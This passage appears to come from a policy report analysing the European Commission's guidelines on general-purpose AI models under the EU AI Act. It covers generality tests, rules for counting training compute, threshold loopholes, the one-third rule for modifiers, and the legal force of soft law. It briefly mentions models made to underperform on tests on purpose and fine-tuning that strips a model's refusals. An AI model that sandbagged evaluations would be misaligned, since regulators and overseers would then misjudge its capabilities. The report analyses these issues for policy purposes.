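The procedure first excludes any model that cannot take instructions for flexible tasks, whether as text, as speech or through a few worked examples. The remaining models answer questions from ADeLe, a collection of more than 16,000 test items. A language model has already rated how much of each ability every item demands. To measure one ability at a given level, the evaluator sets aside items that demand more than that level of any other ability, so a hard calculation in a simple text does not lower a model's reading score. The model's score for the ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time.

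The evaluator then averages the scores, or counts how many of the four abilities reach a pass mark. Burden and colleagues found that the type of average made little difference for the models they examined, but the pass mark made a great deal. They do not prescribe one. With their average scores, two possible marks give these results:

| Model | Average score | Passes at 3.0? | Passes at 4.0? |
|---|---|---|---|
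| OpenAI GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | No | No |
| Meta Llama 3.2, 11 billion parameters | 2.63 | No | No |
| Meta Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 3.73 | Yes | No |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 3.90 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled, 14 billion parameters | 4.13 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | Yes | Yes |

Burden and colleagues think a threshold of 4.0 matches what most people mean by a general-purpose model. They cite GPT-4o as an example, although its average score is just below 4.0. That threshold would also exclude the largest Llama model while admitting a distilled model with one twenty-ninth as many parameters. It fits the Act poorly, though it may rank models fairly by ability. The legislators wrote of models with a billion parameters, yet GPT-3.5 Turbo, which anyone could use to write, translate, summarise and program, would fall below even a threshold of 3.0. The test seems to measure how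 well a model performs more than how many different things it can do.

Testing models would also take developers far more work than estimating compute with a multiplication. They would have to run the tests under standard conditions, make sure the answers had not leaked into the training data, and convince the AI Office they had not made the model underperform on purpose. Comparing the scores with human performance is harder still. Confirming that only one person in 100,000 can solve a question would take a sample of about 100,000 people, so Burden and colleagues suggest extrapolating from easier questions.

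The AI Office wrote in its draft that benchmarks were too immature for this purpose, and in the final guidelines the Commission said only that it might take them into account in future. Benchmarks would be most useful for the exceptions. A developer could keep using compute as a rough guide and run the tests only if it believed its model was narrower than the criterion suggests, or if the AI Office suspected that a model below 10^23 FLOP was general after all. For the coding model, the developer and the AI Office could at least discuss scores on the four abilities as well as the meaning of "wide range". ESM3 would almost certainly fail, because it works with amino acid sequences and can't be tested on verbal comprehension. The Commission would still have to decide whether generality within one field is enough.

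## How the guidelines count training compute and treat modified models

How a provider counts training compute affects whether its model reaches the 10^23 FLOP figure for general-purpose models or the 10^25 threshold for systemic-risk models. The Commission set out most of the counting rules in an annex to its guidelines. It also used a compute figure to decide who is responsible for a model after another company has trained it further.

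### Two ways to estimate training compute

A provider that knows its hardware can use this formula from the European Commission:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips and L is how long they run, in seconds. H is each chip's peak number of operations per second, and U is utilisation, the average share of that peak the chips reach. Suppose a company runs 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, for 60 days at 40% utilisation. The total is 5,000 × (5.184 × 10^6) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40, or about 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP. At 35% utilisation it would be 9.0 × 10^24, below the threshold. Before training, the company can only forecast its utilisation, and Erben and colleagues report typical values from 20% to 60%.

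A provider can also start from the model's design. For a large dense language model, the formula is the one behind the earlier examples:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Running one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter. Working backward to find how each parameter should change takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter for each token.

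This formula leaves out the computation that relates the tokens in a text to one another, which grows with the length of the text. The omitted amount is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation. They recommend the detailed version if developers start to train mostly on very long texts. The Commission limits the simple formula to models with many more parameters than one twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. This hardly restricts its use, because even for an input of a million tokens, one twelfth is only about 83,000, and every modern language model has far more parameters than that.

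Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these active parameters should enter the compute estimate. This is because the aim is to count the operations that training performs. For example, if a model has 600 billion parameters, uses 40 billion for each token and trains on 15 trillion tokens, the estimate is 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all the parameters would wrongly give 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

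The guidelines count all operations equally, whatever the precision of the numbers. Erben and colleagues suggest that the factor of six in the usual formula could fall to as little as 0.16 for models using BitNet, a design that replaces multiplications with much less demanding operations. A model at 10^26 FLOP by the usual formula would then count as 2.7 × 10^24. The Commission's equal-counting rule seems to exclude this reduction.

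Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models and found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They proposed that providers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. With estimates of 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.19 × 10^25, the mean would be just above the threshold. The Commission instead lets providers choose any method, as long as they document their assumptions and the uncertainty. A provider near the threshold therefore has some room to choose the method that gives the lower estimate.

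### The 30% error margin

The Commission accepts an estimate if, in the provider's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A model reported at 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore have a true total of up to 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. The true total can exceed the threshold with any estimate above about 0.77 × 10^25.

The margin allows for error in the estimate but does not raise the threshold to 1.3 × 10^25. Article 51(2) applies to the computation actually used. If a provider estimates 0.8 × 10^25 before training and later finds that it has used 1.04 × 10^25, it must notify the Commission, though it would probably not face a fine for an honest error in the earlier estimate. When training ends, the provider knows how many tokens it used and how long the chips ran. This removes most of the uncertainty, so an estimate made honestly before training may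 no longer be its best judgement.

The margin hardly affects how capable the covered models are, because 30% more compute adds very little capability. It matters to companies because a small difference in the compute count can subject them to all the systemic-risk duties at once.

### What goes into the count

The Commission uses two definitions of training compute. For models outside the systemic-risk class, including when a developer checks the 10^23 figure, it counts only computation that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. To decide whether a model passes 10^25, it counts the cumulative total, which as a general rule includes all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. Generating synthetic data counts only under this broader definition because it does not itself update the parameters.

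The annex gives examples for the broader count:

| Computation | Does it count? | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and other parameter updates | Yes | It contributes directly to the model |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including discarded samples | Yes | The provider had to generate all the samples to select the good ones |
| Training other models whose weights the provider merges or builds on | Yes | None given beyond the general rule |
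| Generating synthetic data that is public | No | It may be indistinguishable from other public data |
| Evaluations and adversarial testing | No | They diagnose the model without improving it |
| Exploratory research and failed data experiments | No | They help only through what people learn from them |
| Training the parent model in distillation | No | None given |
| Training reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning | No | None given |
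| Repeating calculations to save memory | No | None given |

Suppose a company spends 7 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training and 1.5 × 10^24 on later training. It spends another 2 × 10^24 on generating private synthetic data, of which it keeps a tenth. Failed experiments take 1.5 × 10^24 and a reward model 0.5 × 10^24. The model also learns from a larger parent model that took 5 × 10^25 to train. The total depends on the rule:

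| Counting rule | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission's guidelines | 1.05 × 10^25 | Yes |
| The same, but only for the synthetic samples the company keeps | 8.7 × 10^24 | No |
| The same, but with no synthetic data | 8.5 × 10^24 | No |
| All the company's computation except the parent's training | 1.25 × 10^25 | Yes |
| All of it, including the parent's training | 6.25 × 10^25 | Yes |

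The company might be able to reach the third row by publishing its synthetic data. The guidelines don't count compute used to generate publicly accessible data, and they set no condition on who published it or why. The Commission's reason for this exclusion fits the case badly, since a company can easily tell its own data apart from the rest of the internet. But publishing would give competitors the data, so few companies are likely to do it just to lower their count.

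A provider that trains on private data generated by another company's model should count the operations used to generate it, but the other company may not disclose how large its model is. Erben and colleagues mentioned a training dataset whose makers used 17 models, many of them with undisclosed compute figures. Partly for this reason, they recommended leaving reusable synthetic data out of the count, though they conceded that recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the things to include.

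The Commission also counts compute from existing models more strictly than Erben and colleagues proposed. They suggested that when a developer combines several models into a mixture-of-experts model, only the largest should count. Ten models trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP each would then count as 2 × 10^24 FLOP, but the guidelines count them as 2 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues admitted that their approach could let a developer hide computation. The Commission's approach tends to overstate what merged models can do, because merging usually adds much less capability than the combined compute suggests.

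Exclusions also make the hardware method harder to use. Records of chip use cover everything the chips did, including repeated calculations, so a provider that wants to subtract part of the work must track that part separately. Erben and colleagues warned that rules for particular techniques encourage developers to design their training around those rules. The Commission expects to change its list of exclusions as technology evolves. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates the guidelines on general-purpose AI to 18 July 2026, exactly a year after the Commission's 2025 text, which may be an error or may refer to a newer version.

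### Which loopholes the guidelines close

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examined four techniques that could help developers stay below a threshold without giving up capability. They wrote before the guidelines existed, so the last column compares their concerns with the Commission's later rules:

| Technique | How it works | Estimated saving in training compute | Under the guidelines |
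|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The developer continues to train a model that is just below the threshold | None | Closed for the same provider |
| Model reuse, including distillation | A new model learns from an existing one | Up to tenfold | Largely open |
| Model expansion | The developer adds untrained parameters to a trained model and continues training | 20–76% | Closed if the combined total passes 10^25 |
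| More computation during use | The developer trains less and lets the model work longer on each request | About a hundredfold, for 100 to 1,000 times more computation per request | Open |

Pistillo and Villalobos thought the Act probably already counted fine-tuning compute, but were unsure whether it counted small amounts. The Commission counts all of it. This also addresses most of the concern about expansion, because the compute used to train the original weights counts towards the larger model's total. A developer that uses expansion to reach the same capability with a total below 10^25 FLOP still falls outside the presumption, but this is an ordinary efficiency gain that no rule about which compute to count could capture.

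Distillation is the most important gap. The Commission counts the compute a parent model uses to generate private training data for a new model, but this will usually be much less than the compute used to train the parent. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed covering a model whenever its parent was above the threshold, or lowering the EU threshold to 10^24 FLOP for models that learn from others. The lower threshold reflects a tenfold saving in compute, which is a rough upper estimate based partly on how much smaller the new models were than their parents. In one comparison they cite, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving.

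They also worried that a company could train a large parent model, keep it secret and sell only the small one. The guidelines may partly prevent this, because the Commission treats a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others. A secret parent that produces the training data for a commercial model might meet that description. Its provider would then have duties for the parent, but could still have none for the small model.

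Pistillo and Villalobos suggested converting the extra computation a model does during use into an equivalent amount of training compute and adding it to the total. However, customers often decide how long a model works on a request, and they can change this after the model is released. A provider could therefore no longer estimate the total before training, and that early estimate is one of the main reasons for using training compute.

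### Later versions and distilled models

The Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with its large pre-training run. Any later development by the provider, or on its behalf, counts as part of the same model, whether it happens before or after release. A provider can therefore maintain one set of documentation and one continuing risk assessment for a series of updates, but the model's compute total also carries over from each update to the next.

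The broad definition may also affect deadlines. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 get extra time to comply, and the Commission applies this extension to their entire lifecycle. A version built on such a model and released in 2026 could apparently keep the August 2027 deadline, while a competitor's new model would have to comply at once. This gives companies a reason to keep improving an old model instead of training a new one.

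The lifecycle rule is harder to reconcile with the treatment of distillation. In the earlier example, a company trains a large model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and distils it into a small one with 5 × 10^24. The Commission mentions distillation as one of the ways a provider develops a model, which suggests that the small model belongs to the large one's lifecycle and shares its systemic-risk status. Yet the Commission's counting rules leave out the parent's training "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". Under those rules, the small model has its own total and stays below the threshold.

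One way to reconcile the two rules is to say that a small model starts its own lifecycle when it has its own large pre-training run. Two equally capable small models could then be classified differently depending on how the company makes them. If the company starts with random weights, the parent's 5 × 10^25 FLOP would not count. If it removes parts of the parent and retrains the rest, the full amount would count because the small model builds on the parent's weights.

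The conflict does not arise when a company distils somebody else's model, because the lifecycle rule covers only development by the original provider or on its behalf. Excluding the parent model's training compute also makes more sense in that case, since the company may not know how much was used.

### The one-third rule

In the Commission's view, an independent company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For an original trained with 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

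The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. If the company updates all the parameters, the formula is 6 × P × D for both the original training and the modification. P is the same in both, so the company exceeds the threshold when it uses more than a third as many tokens as the original provider, or more than 5 trillion for a model trained on 15 trillion. Many companies reduce computation by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of added parameters. Erben and colleagues estimate that each unchanged parameter requires four operations per token instead of six, so such a company could use about half as many tokens as the original provider before exceeding the threshold.

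The modifier may not know how much compute the original took. If it also cannot estimate the amount, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold:

| Original model | Line if the modifier knows the compute | Line if it neither knows nor can estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic-risk model trained with 10^26 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Other general-purpose model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP | 2 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |

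A company that spends 5 × 10^24 FLOP on modifying the first model is well below the line if it knows the model's original training compute, but above the substitute line if it does not. It can therefore take on duties because the original provider keeps that figure secret. The effect is larger for the second model, where a modification using less than 1% of the original training compute could cross the substitute line.

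These situations may be uncommon. Anyone who downloads a model can see how many parameters it has and needs only the number of training tokens to estimate its compute. Customers of a closed model usually fine-tune it through the provider's online service, and the provider keeps control of the weights. The Commission considers that control an important factor in deciding who modified the model, so the customer may not count as the modifier.

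### Is a third the right place for the line?

The Commission admits that few modifications may meet its criterion at present, and describes it as mainly forward-looking. Fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of the original compute, and even some very large modifications would stay below a third. According to Erben and colleagues, DeepSeek used roughly 20% of the compute for its R1 model on later training that greatly improved its reasoning, and most of the rest on pre-training. The later training therefore took about a quarter as much compute as the pre-training, so an independent company that did the same work on DeepSeek's base model would not have met the criterion.

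Pistillo and Villalobos recommended a much lower figure for deciding when fine-tuning should count towards a threshold. Using published results on how performance improves with scale, they calculated that 14.4% more compute reduces a model's prediction error by 2%, which is about the smallest improvement that can be distinguished from random variation. They rounded the compute figure up to 15%. By the same formula, a third more compute reduces the error by about 4%. The Commission can reasonably reply that a measurable change may not be significant.

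It would also be hard to show that a third more compute is significant, at least for general ability. With the same methods, that increase equals only about a month of progress at the frontier, by Ho and colleagues' measure. What the training teaches matters much more than how much compute it uses. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a fine-tuning method that drastically improved performance on some tasks with only 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training compute.

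The Commission explains that it places systemic-risk duties on those whose modifications exceed the compute threshold because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the risk. This implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones. If a little fine-tuning can remove an open model's refusals, the original provider would have to consider that in its own risk assessment, even though it cannot control what people do with the weights.

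The Commission also does not explain whether to add up successive modifications, even when the same company makes them all. Suppose three companies in turn each add 30% of the original model's compute. The final model has almost twice the compute of the original, but none of the three companies has exceeded the threshold for modifications. Pistillo and Villalobos wanted repeated fine-tuning to be added up for their 15% figure.

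### Modified systemic-risk models

A modifier that becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model needs to document only the modification, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added.

If the original is a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities and classifies it as a systemic-risk model. The modifier must then notify the Commission and meet the extra duties, but it can contest the classification in its notice, for instance by showing that the original was already outdated and that the modification did little to improve it. The guidelines are non-binding, which raises the question of whether they can create such a presumption.

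This presumption may add little for most models. When a developer builds on existing weights, the compute used to produce them counts toward the new model's total, so a modified version of a model above 10^25 FLOP will also be above that threshold. The presumption matters more for a model that the Commission designated despite its lower compute, because a modified version might otherwise fall outside the systemic-risk class.

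The rules leave a gap just below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another modifies it using a further 2.5 × 10^24. The total of 1.05 × 10^25 is enough for the legal presumption, but the modification took only 31% as much compute as the original model, so the modifier does not meet the one-third criterion for becoming a provider. The original provider's own model never crossed the threshold. The same can happen with any original model between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The Commission could treat the crossing itself as a significant change, since the one-third criterion is only indicative, but the modifier would have little warning.

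### Measuring the change in behaviour

An alternative is to test how much a modification changes the model. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) proposed ways to do this in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, another external study for the Joint Research Centre. They would apply the same measure whoever made the change, whereas the Commission treats a provider's own later work as part of the same model, however much that work changes it.

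Their preferred method uses the four abilities that Burden and colleagues proposed for measuring generality. The evaluator scores the model on each ability before and after the modification, then adds up the absolute differences to get a distance. If the scores change from 3.5, 4.0, 3.0 and 3.5 to 3.7, 4.1, 3.1 and 4.5, the distance is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.4. When several modifications change each ability in the same direction, their distances add up to the total change. The method would help with the series of 30% modifications, because a regulator could compare the final model with the original.

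They also consider comparing the two models' answers question by question. The measure is:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would agree by chance. If the observed agreement is 0.80 and the expected agreement is 0.60, κ is 0.5. Identical, fully confident answers would give a κ of 1, and a lower κ means the modification has changed more of the model's behaviour.

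Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the ability scores because the Act defines general-purpose models by their wide range of tasks. They acknowledge that this method would miss a modification that improves only a few specific skills. That is a serious weakness for systemic risk, since a model could become much better at designing pathogens without changing much on average. Comparing answers in a chosen field would be more useful for detecting such a change. Neither method fully captures changes in a model's tendencies, such as the removal of refusals, and they leave broader tests of these to future work.

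Testing would also take more work than counting operations, and a modifier would not know its status until it had finished. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore discuss simpler indicators, including the cost of the modification, the compute, and the amount and variety of data. To find out which work, they suggest applying a technique at different strengths to several models and measuring how much their abilities change. If compute predicted the change well, a regulator could use the results to set a compute threshold. They expect the threshold to differ between techniques, because some fine-tuning methods achieve much more per operation than others. The Commission cites no such experiments for its one-third figure, and Pacchiardi and colleagues leave the choice of any threshold to policymakers.

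An industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, supports using compute as an imperfect measure for now, because companies can track it more easily than the quality of their data. It also calls for an alternative based on capabilities. *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, is more critical and regards one-dimensional compute thresholds as a departure from the Act's original technology-neutral approach.

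Another difficulty is that many changes never touch the model's weights. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, found that regulators and researchers often leave the boundary between a model and a system unclear, which makes it hard to tell whether a modification has changed the model or the system. They propose that a model consists of its architecture and trained parameters, while a system also includes components such as the interface. Pacchiardi and colleagues similarly treat better prompts and access to tools as changes to the system. On this view, a company could turn a chatbot model into an agent that works independently for hours, and it would not have modified the model or used any training compute. The one-third rule would not apply to the company, though it might still have duties under the Act's separate rules for AI systems.

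## How far non-binding guidelines bind

The 10^23 FLOP line, the one-third rule and most of the rules for counting compute come from the Commission's guidelines, not the Act. The guidelines do not bind providers, although the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It is less clear whether the Commission must follow them itself, and whether it may settle such questions in guidelines at all.

### What kind of document this is

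Article 96 of the Act, as consolidated on the European Commission's *Article 96* page, requires the Commission to develop guidelines on applying the Act in practice. It lists seven topics to cover "in particular", and general-purpose models are not one of them. The closest is "substantial modification", but the Act defines that term for AI systems, not for models. Because the list is open-ended, the Commission can still publish guidelines on general-purpose models under its general duty to develop guidelines, but that duty gives it no power to add obligations to the Act.

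Article 96 also requires the Commission to involve the AI Board. The Commission consulted the public for a month in spring 2025 and presented a later version of the guidelines to the Board on 30 June, less than three weeks before it published the final text. Neither Parliament nor the Council had the veto they would have over a delegated act.

Lawyers call non-binding guidelines soft law. Stefan, a legal scholar, quotes the most common definition, by Snyder: "rules of conduct which, in principle, have no legally binding force" but may have practical effects. The Commission accepts that the Court of Justice ultimately decides what the Act means, and reserves the right to "withdraw or amend" its guidelines in light of experience, new technology, market changes or court rulings.

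Even the date the guidelines took effect is slightly uncertain. In July 2025 the Commission approved the content of a draft, leaving formal adoption for later. It used the same two-step procedure in July 2026 for guidelines on transparency, which the European Commission (2026) said would apply only once it had formally adopted them in all languages. BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers* (2025), a summary from the University of Trento, dates the enactment of the general-purpose AI guidelines to November 2025. If those guidelines also applied only after formal adoption, providers had legal duties from 2 August 2025 but no formally applicable guidelines for about three months.

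### Legal certainty and legitimate expectations

Legal certainty is one of two general principles of EU law that protect people who plan around official rules. It requires rules to be clear and precise enough for those they affect to foresee the consequences. In *Dansk Rørindustri and Others v Commission of the European Communities* (2005), the European Court of Justice accepted that a rule can be foreseeable even if a company needs legal advice to understand it, and that businesses should take special care in assessing the risks of their trade. An AI developer therefore can't defeat a rule merely by showing that it had to consult a lawyer and an engineer.

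The principle of legitimate expectations protects people who relied on an assurance from an EU authority. According to Nordic Procurement Enforcement's *Legitimate expectations*, which cites a judgment of the EU's lower court, the assurance must be precise, unconditional and consistent, and come from an authorised and reliable source. An assurance cannot override the clear wording of a law. In *Dansk Rørindustri*, the judges held that traders cannot expect a situation to continue if the Commission has discretion to change it.

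### When the Commission must follow its own text

*Dansk Rørindustri* is the main authority on how far guidelines bind the institution that issues them. The Commission had fined a cartel of companies that made pipes for district heating. It calculated the fines with a method it had published only after the infringements, and the companies objected to both the method and its retroactive use.

The companies lost, but the European Court of Justice set out a principle that helps others. An institution limits its own discretion when it publishes general rules and announces that it will apply them. If it then departs from them, it risks breaching equal treatment or legitimate expectations. The EU courts allow a departure in an individual case if the institution gives reasons compatible with equal treatment. The legal basis for the fines was a regulation, not the fining guidelines, but the guidelines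 could still have legal effects "on certain conditions and depending on their content".

The fining guidelines set out a method of calculation, while the AI guidelines set out numbers and warn that each case needs its own assessment. When the Commission treats an AI developer's case as an exception, it may therefore be applying its guidelines rather than departing from them.

In *Expedia* (2012), the European Court of Justice dealt with numerical thresholds. EU competition law forbids agreements that appreciably restrict competition, and a Commission notice gave market shares below which the Commission considered an agreement too minor to matter. For companies that do not compete with each other, the threshold was 15% each. The French competition authority had fined Expedia over a joint venture with the railway company SNCF to sell train tickets online. Expedia argued that the agreement fell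 below the notice's thresholds.

The Court held that a national authority could apply the prohibition to an agreement below the thresholds, provided it appreciably restricted competition. According to JD Supra, the notice bound only the Commission, which had limited its own discretion by publishing it.

AI developers are safer than Expedia was, because only the Commission enforces the chapter on general-purpose models. No national authority can fine a provider for breaching it when, under the Commission's guidelines, there is no breach. But judges can still decide that a model below a threshold meets the legal definition.

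### What national courts do with soft law

National judges may encounter the guidelines in private disputes. For example, a software company might refuse to pay for a model because the supplier never provided the documentation required for general-purpose models. The court would then have to decide whether the model was general-purpose.

In *Salvatore Grimaldi v Fonds des maladies professionnelles* (1989), a Brussels labour tribunal asked the European Court of Justice about Commission recommendations on a European list of occupational diseases. The Court held that recommendations create no rights that a person can enforce before a national court, but that national judges must take them into consideration, especially where they help explain national measures or supplement binding EU law. *Grimaldi* concerned formal recommendations, but its reasoning probably extends to guidelines. If so, the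 court hearing the software dispute would have to consider the 10^23 FLOP line, but could still find that a model trained with less compute was general-purpose.

### Challenging the guidelines themselves

A company that thinks the guidelines misread the Act can hardly ask the EU courts to annul them. In *Grimaldi* the Court noted that the treaty excluded recommendations from direct annulment actions. It confirmed this in *Belgium v Commission* (C-16/16 P, 2018), where Belgium sought to annul a Commission recommendation on online gambling. The Court concluded from the recommendation's wording, content and context that the Commission had not intended it to bind anyone, and rejected the action as inadmissible.

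Judges look at whether a document's content is meant to bind, whatever its label. In 1997 the Court annulled a Commission communication on pension funds (C-57/95) that was presented as explaining existing law but imposed new obligations. The disclaimer in the AI guidelines makes annulment less likely, and the two-month period for seeking it has passed.

A party can also challenge guidelines indirectly, through a national court, as happened in *FBF* (C-911/19, 2021). The French regulator had announced that it would comply with European Banking Authority guidelines on how banks should design and sell retail products, and France's banking federation challenged that announcement in a French court. The Court of Justice held that nobody could seek annulment of the guidelines directly, because they were not binding, but that it could review their validity when a national court asked. It then found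 that the authority had stayed within its powers.

*FBF* depended on a national regulator having adopted the guidelines as its own practice. No national regulator does this for general-purpose models, so a provider would need a private dispute such as the one over documentation. Otherwise it can wait for the Commission to reject its arguments, designate its model or fine it, and then argue before the General Court that the decision rests on a misreading of the Act.

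### Relying on the 10^23 line

Suppose a company trains a text model with 3 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens, which takes about 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP. The company concludes that the model is not general-purpose and publishes no summary of its training data. A year later, the AI Office tests the model and finds that it can competently write, translate, summarise and program.

The company could not stop the Commission from treating the model as general-purpose. The guidelines allow for models that fail the criterion but "exceptionally" have the required generality, and a court would decide the matter under Article 3(63). A claim based on legitimate expectations would probably fail too, because the assurance was conditional.

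The guidelines would help much more against a fine, which requires intent or negligence. A company that calculated its compute carefully, recorded the result and had no test results suggesting otherwise could argue strongly that it was not negligent. It could also invoke equal treatment if the Commission had ignored comparable models from other companies, although the company might not know about those models.

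The Commission would face a harder question if it later lowered the threshold in its guidelines to 5 × 10^22 FLOP and wanted to fine the same company for the preceding year. In *Dansk Rørindustri*, the judges held that even a change in enforcement policy can breach the ban on retroactive punishment if companies could not reasonably have foreseen it. The pipe makers in that case could foresee higher fines, because the Commission had always been free to raise them within the statutory limits.

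The AI company has a better argument than the cartel members did, because a cartel is illegal whatever the fine, whereas the company had an official reason to think that it was not breaking the law. The Commission would answer that it had warned that its approach might change, and that Article 3(63) had applied throughout. The outcome would probably depend on negligence again.

### Relying on the one-third rule

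A company that modifies someone else's model may have a slightly stronger case. Suppose it uses a quarter of the original training compute and concludes that it has not become a provider. The guidelines expressly provide for exceptions to the 10^23 criterion in both directions, but they contain no such passage for the one-third criterion.

The European Commission's FAQ goes further, stating that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. Taken alone, that sentence is a fairly precise promise that no modifier below that threshold has to comply.

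The Commission's position is not consistent, though. In the guidelines, the threshold of one-third of the original compute only indicates the kind of significant change that makes a modifier a provider. The FAQ adds that a case-by-case assessment "will always be necessary". A company that used 1% of the original compute to remove an open model's refusals could therefore still face an argument that it had changed the systemic risk significantly. It could cite the FAQ to contest a fine for past conduct, but perhaps not to avoid a provider's duties in future.

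### Where interpretation ends

The guidelines cannot change the 10^25 threshold. If the Commission used them to raise the presumption to 3 × 10^25, a court would disregard the new figure, because the Act requires a delegated act for that change. The Commission might still decide not to enforce the Act against providers of models between the two figures, but those providers would still have their legal duties.

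The counting rules are harder to judge because they can have the same effect as changing the threshold without altering the number. If the Commission stopped counting reinforcement learning, for example, some models now above 10^25 FLOP would fall below it. One test of whether a guideline interprets the Act or changes it is whether the Court could reach the same result from the Act's wording and purpose alone. The table applies this test to several of the Commission's positions.

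| Position in the guidelines | Basis in the Act | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP and certain outputs suggest a general-purpose model | "Significant generality" in Article 3(63), with no number | Interpretation, if the exceptions are real |
| An estimate may be off by 30% | Article 51(2) applies to the compute actually used | A practical rule on evidence, which leaves the threshold alone |
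| Compute for generating public synthetic data does not count | Recital 111 includes synthetic data generation without this exception | Doubtful |
| A modifier that uses more than a third of the original compute becomes a provider | The definition of "provider", and recital 97 on modified models | Interpretation, though the figure itself is a choice |
| A modified systemic-risk model has high-impact capabilities unless its provider shows otherwise | Article 51(2) creates a presumption only above 10^25 FLOP | Close to a new rule |

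The exclusion of public synthetic data may never come before a judge. It benefits the companies that could most easily challenge it, while their competitors and civil society groups would struggle to bring a case. Courts are therefore less likely to correct guidelines that narrow the law than guidelines that widen it.

The test also explains some of the Commission's caution. A strict line at 10^23 FLOP would give developers more certainty, but it would replace the definition in Article 3(63) with a different one. The Commission's power to adopt delegated acts under Article 51(3) covers the thresholds for systemic risk, not that definition. The word "exceptionally" therefore helps keep the 10^23 line lawful. The Commission is less careful in its passage on modifiers, where it describes 10^23 as the threshold at which a model is "presumed" to be general-purpose. If it enforced the figure that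 way, it would be relying on a presumption that the legislators did not create.

### The presumption for modified models

The strongest objection concerns the presumption that a heavily modified systemic-risk model still has high-impact capabilities, which means the modifier must notify the Commission. In two footnotes, the Commission says that only two "requirements" trigger this duty: the compute threshold that legislators set in the Act and the Commission's own criterion for modifications.

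One can argue from Article 51 that the guidelines add a rule. The legislators created one presumption of high-impact capabilities, tied it to one compute threshold, and provided for delegated acts to supplement the benchmarks and indicators. A new fact from which the Commission infers high-impact capabilities looks like a new indicator. By putting it in guidelines, the Commission avoids the veto that Parliament or the Council could use against a delegated act. A provider that fails to notify may also face a fine, so the consequences go beyond advice.

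The Commission could reply that it is only interpreting "provider" and "model". Recital 97 recognises that companies may turn a model into a new one by modifying or fine-tuning it, but the Act does not specify when this makes them providers. Someone has to set a threshold, and one-third excludes most of the companies that might otherwise worry about their status. The Commission could add that the duty to notify already applies to any model with high-impact capabilities, whatever its compute. If the original model was among the most advanced, a heavily modified version probably is too, and a modifier that disagrees can contest the classification.

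This reply is convincing on who counts as a provider but weaker on the presumption, because an inference that is usually correct does not by itself shift the burden of proof. This weakness matters mainly for modified versions of designated models, whose total compute may be below 10^25 FLOP.

Suppose the Commission designates a model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP because millions of people use it through popular office software. Another company downloads the weights and modifies them with 8 × 10^23 FLOP, or 40% of the original compute. The total is 2.8 × 10^24, far below the threshold in the Act. The new version has no users yet, and the original was never among the most capable models. Under the Act alone, the Commission would have to justify designating this version too, and the company's duties would begin only when the Commission informed it of the decision. Under the guidelines, the company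 would have to notify the Commission and argue that its version should not be subject to those duties.

The inference fails here because the original model was designated for its reach, not its capabilities. The guidelines are also inconsistent on this case. The main text applies the presumption to modified versions of any model classified as having systemic risk, while the footnotes mention only originals with high-impact capabilities. Under the footnotes' narrower wording, the presumption would not cover this company.

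A court could avoid striking down the Commission's approach by reading the presumption as a statement about evidence. The Commission could then start from the original model's capabilities, but if the modifier disputed them, the Commission would have to prove that the new model was among the most advanced. A delegated act would be the safer way to give the presumption its full legal effect.

### Have the guidelines changed?

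As far as public records show, the European Commission had published no revised guidelines by early December 2026. In May 2026, its page for the *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still offered the text of 18 July 2025 in all 24 official languages. In August, a Portuguese government list, *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*, gave the same date for the guidelines.

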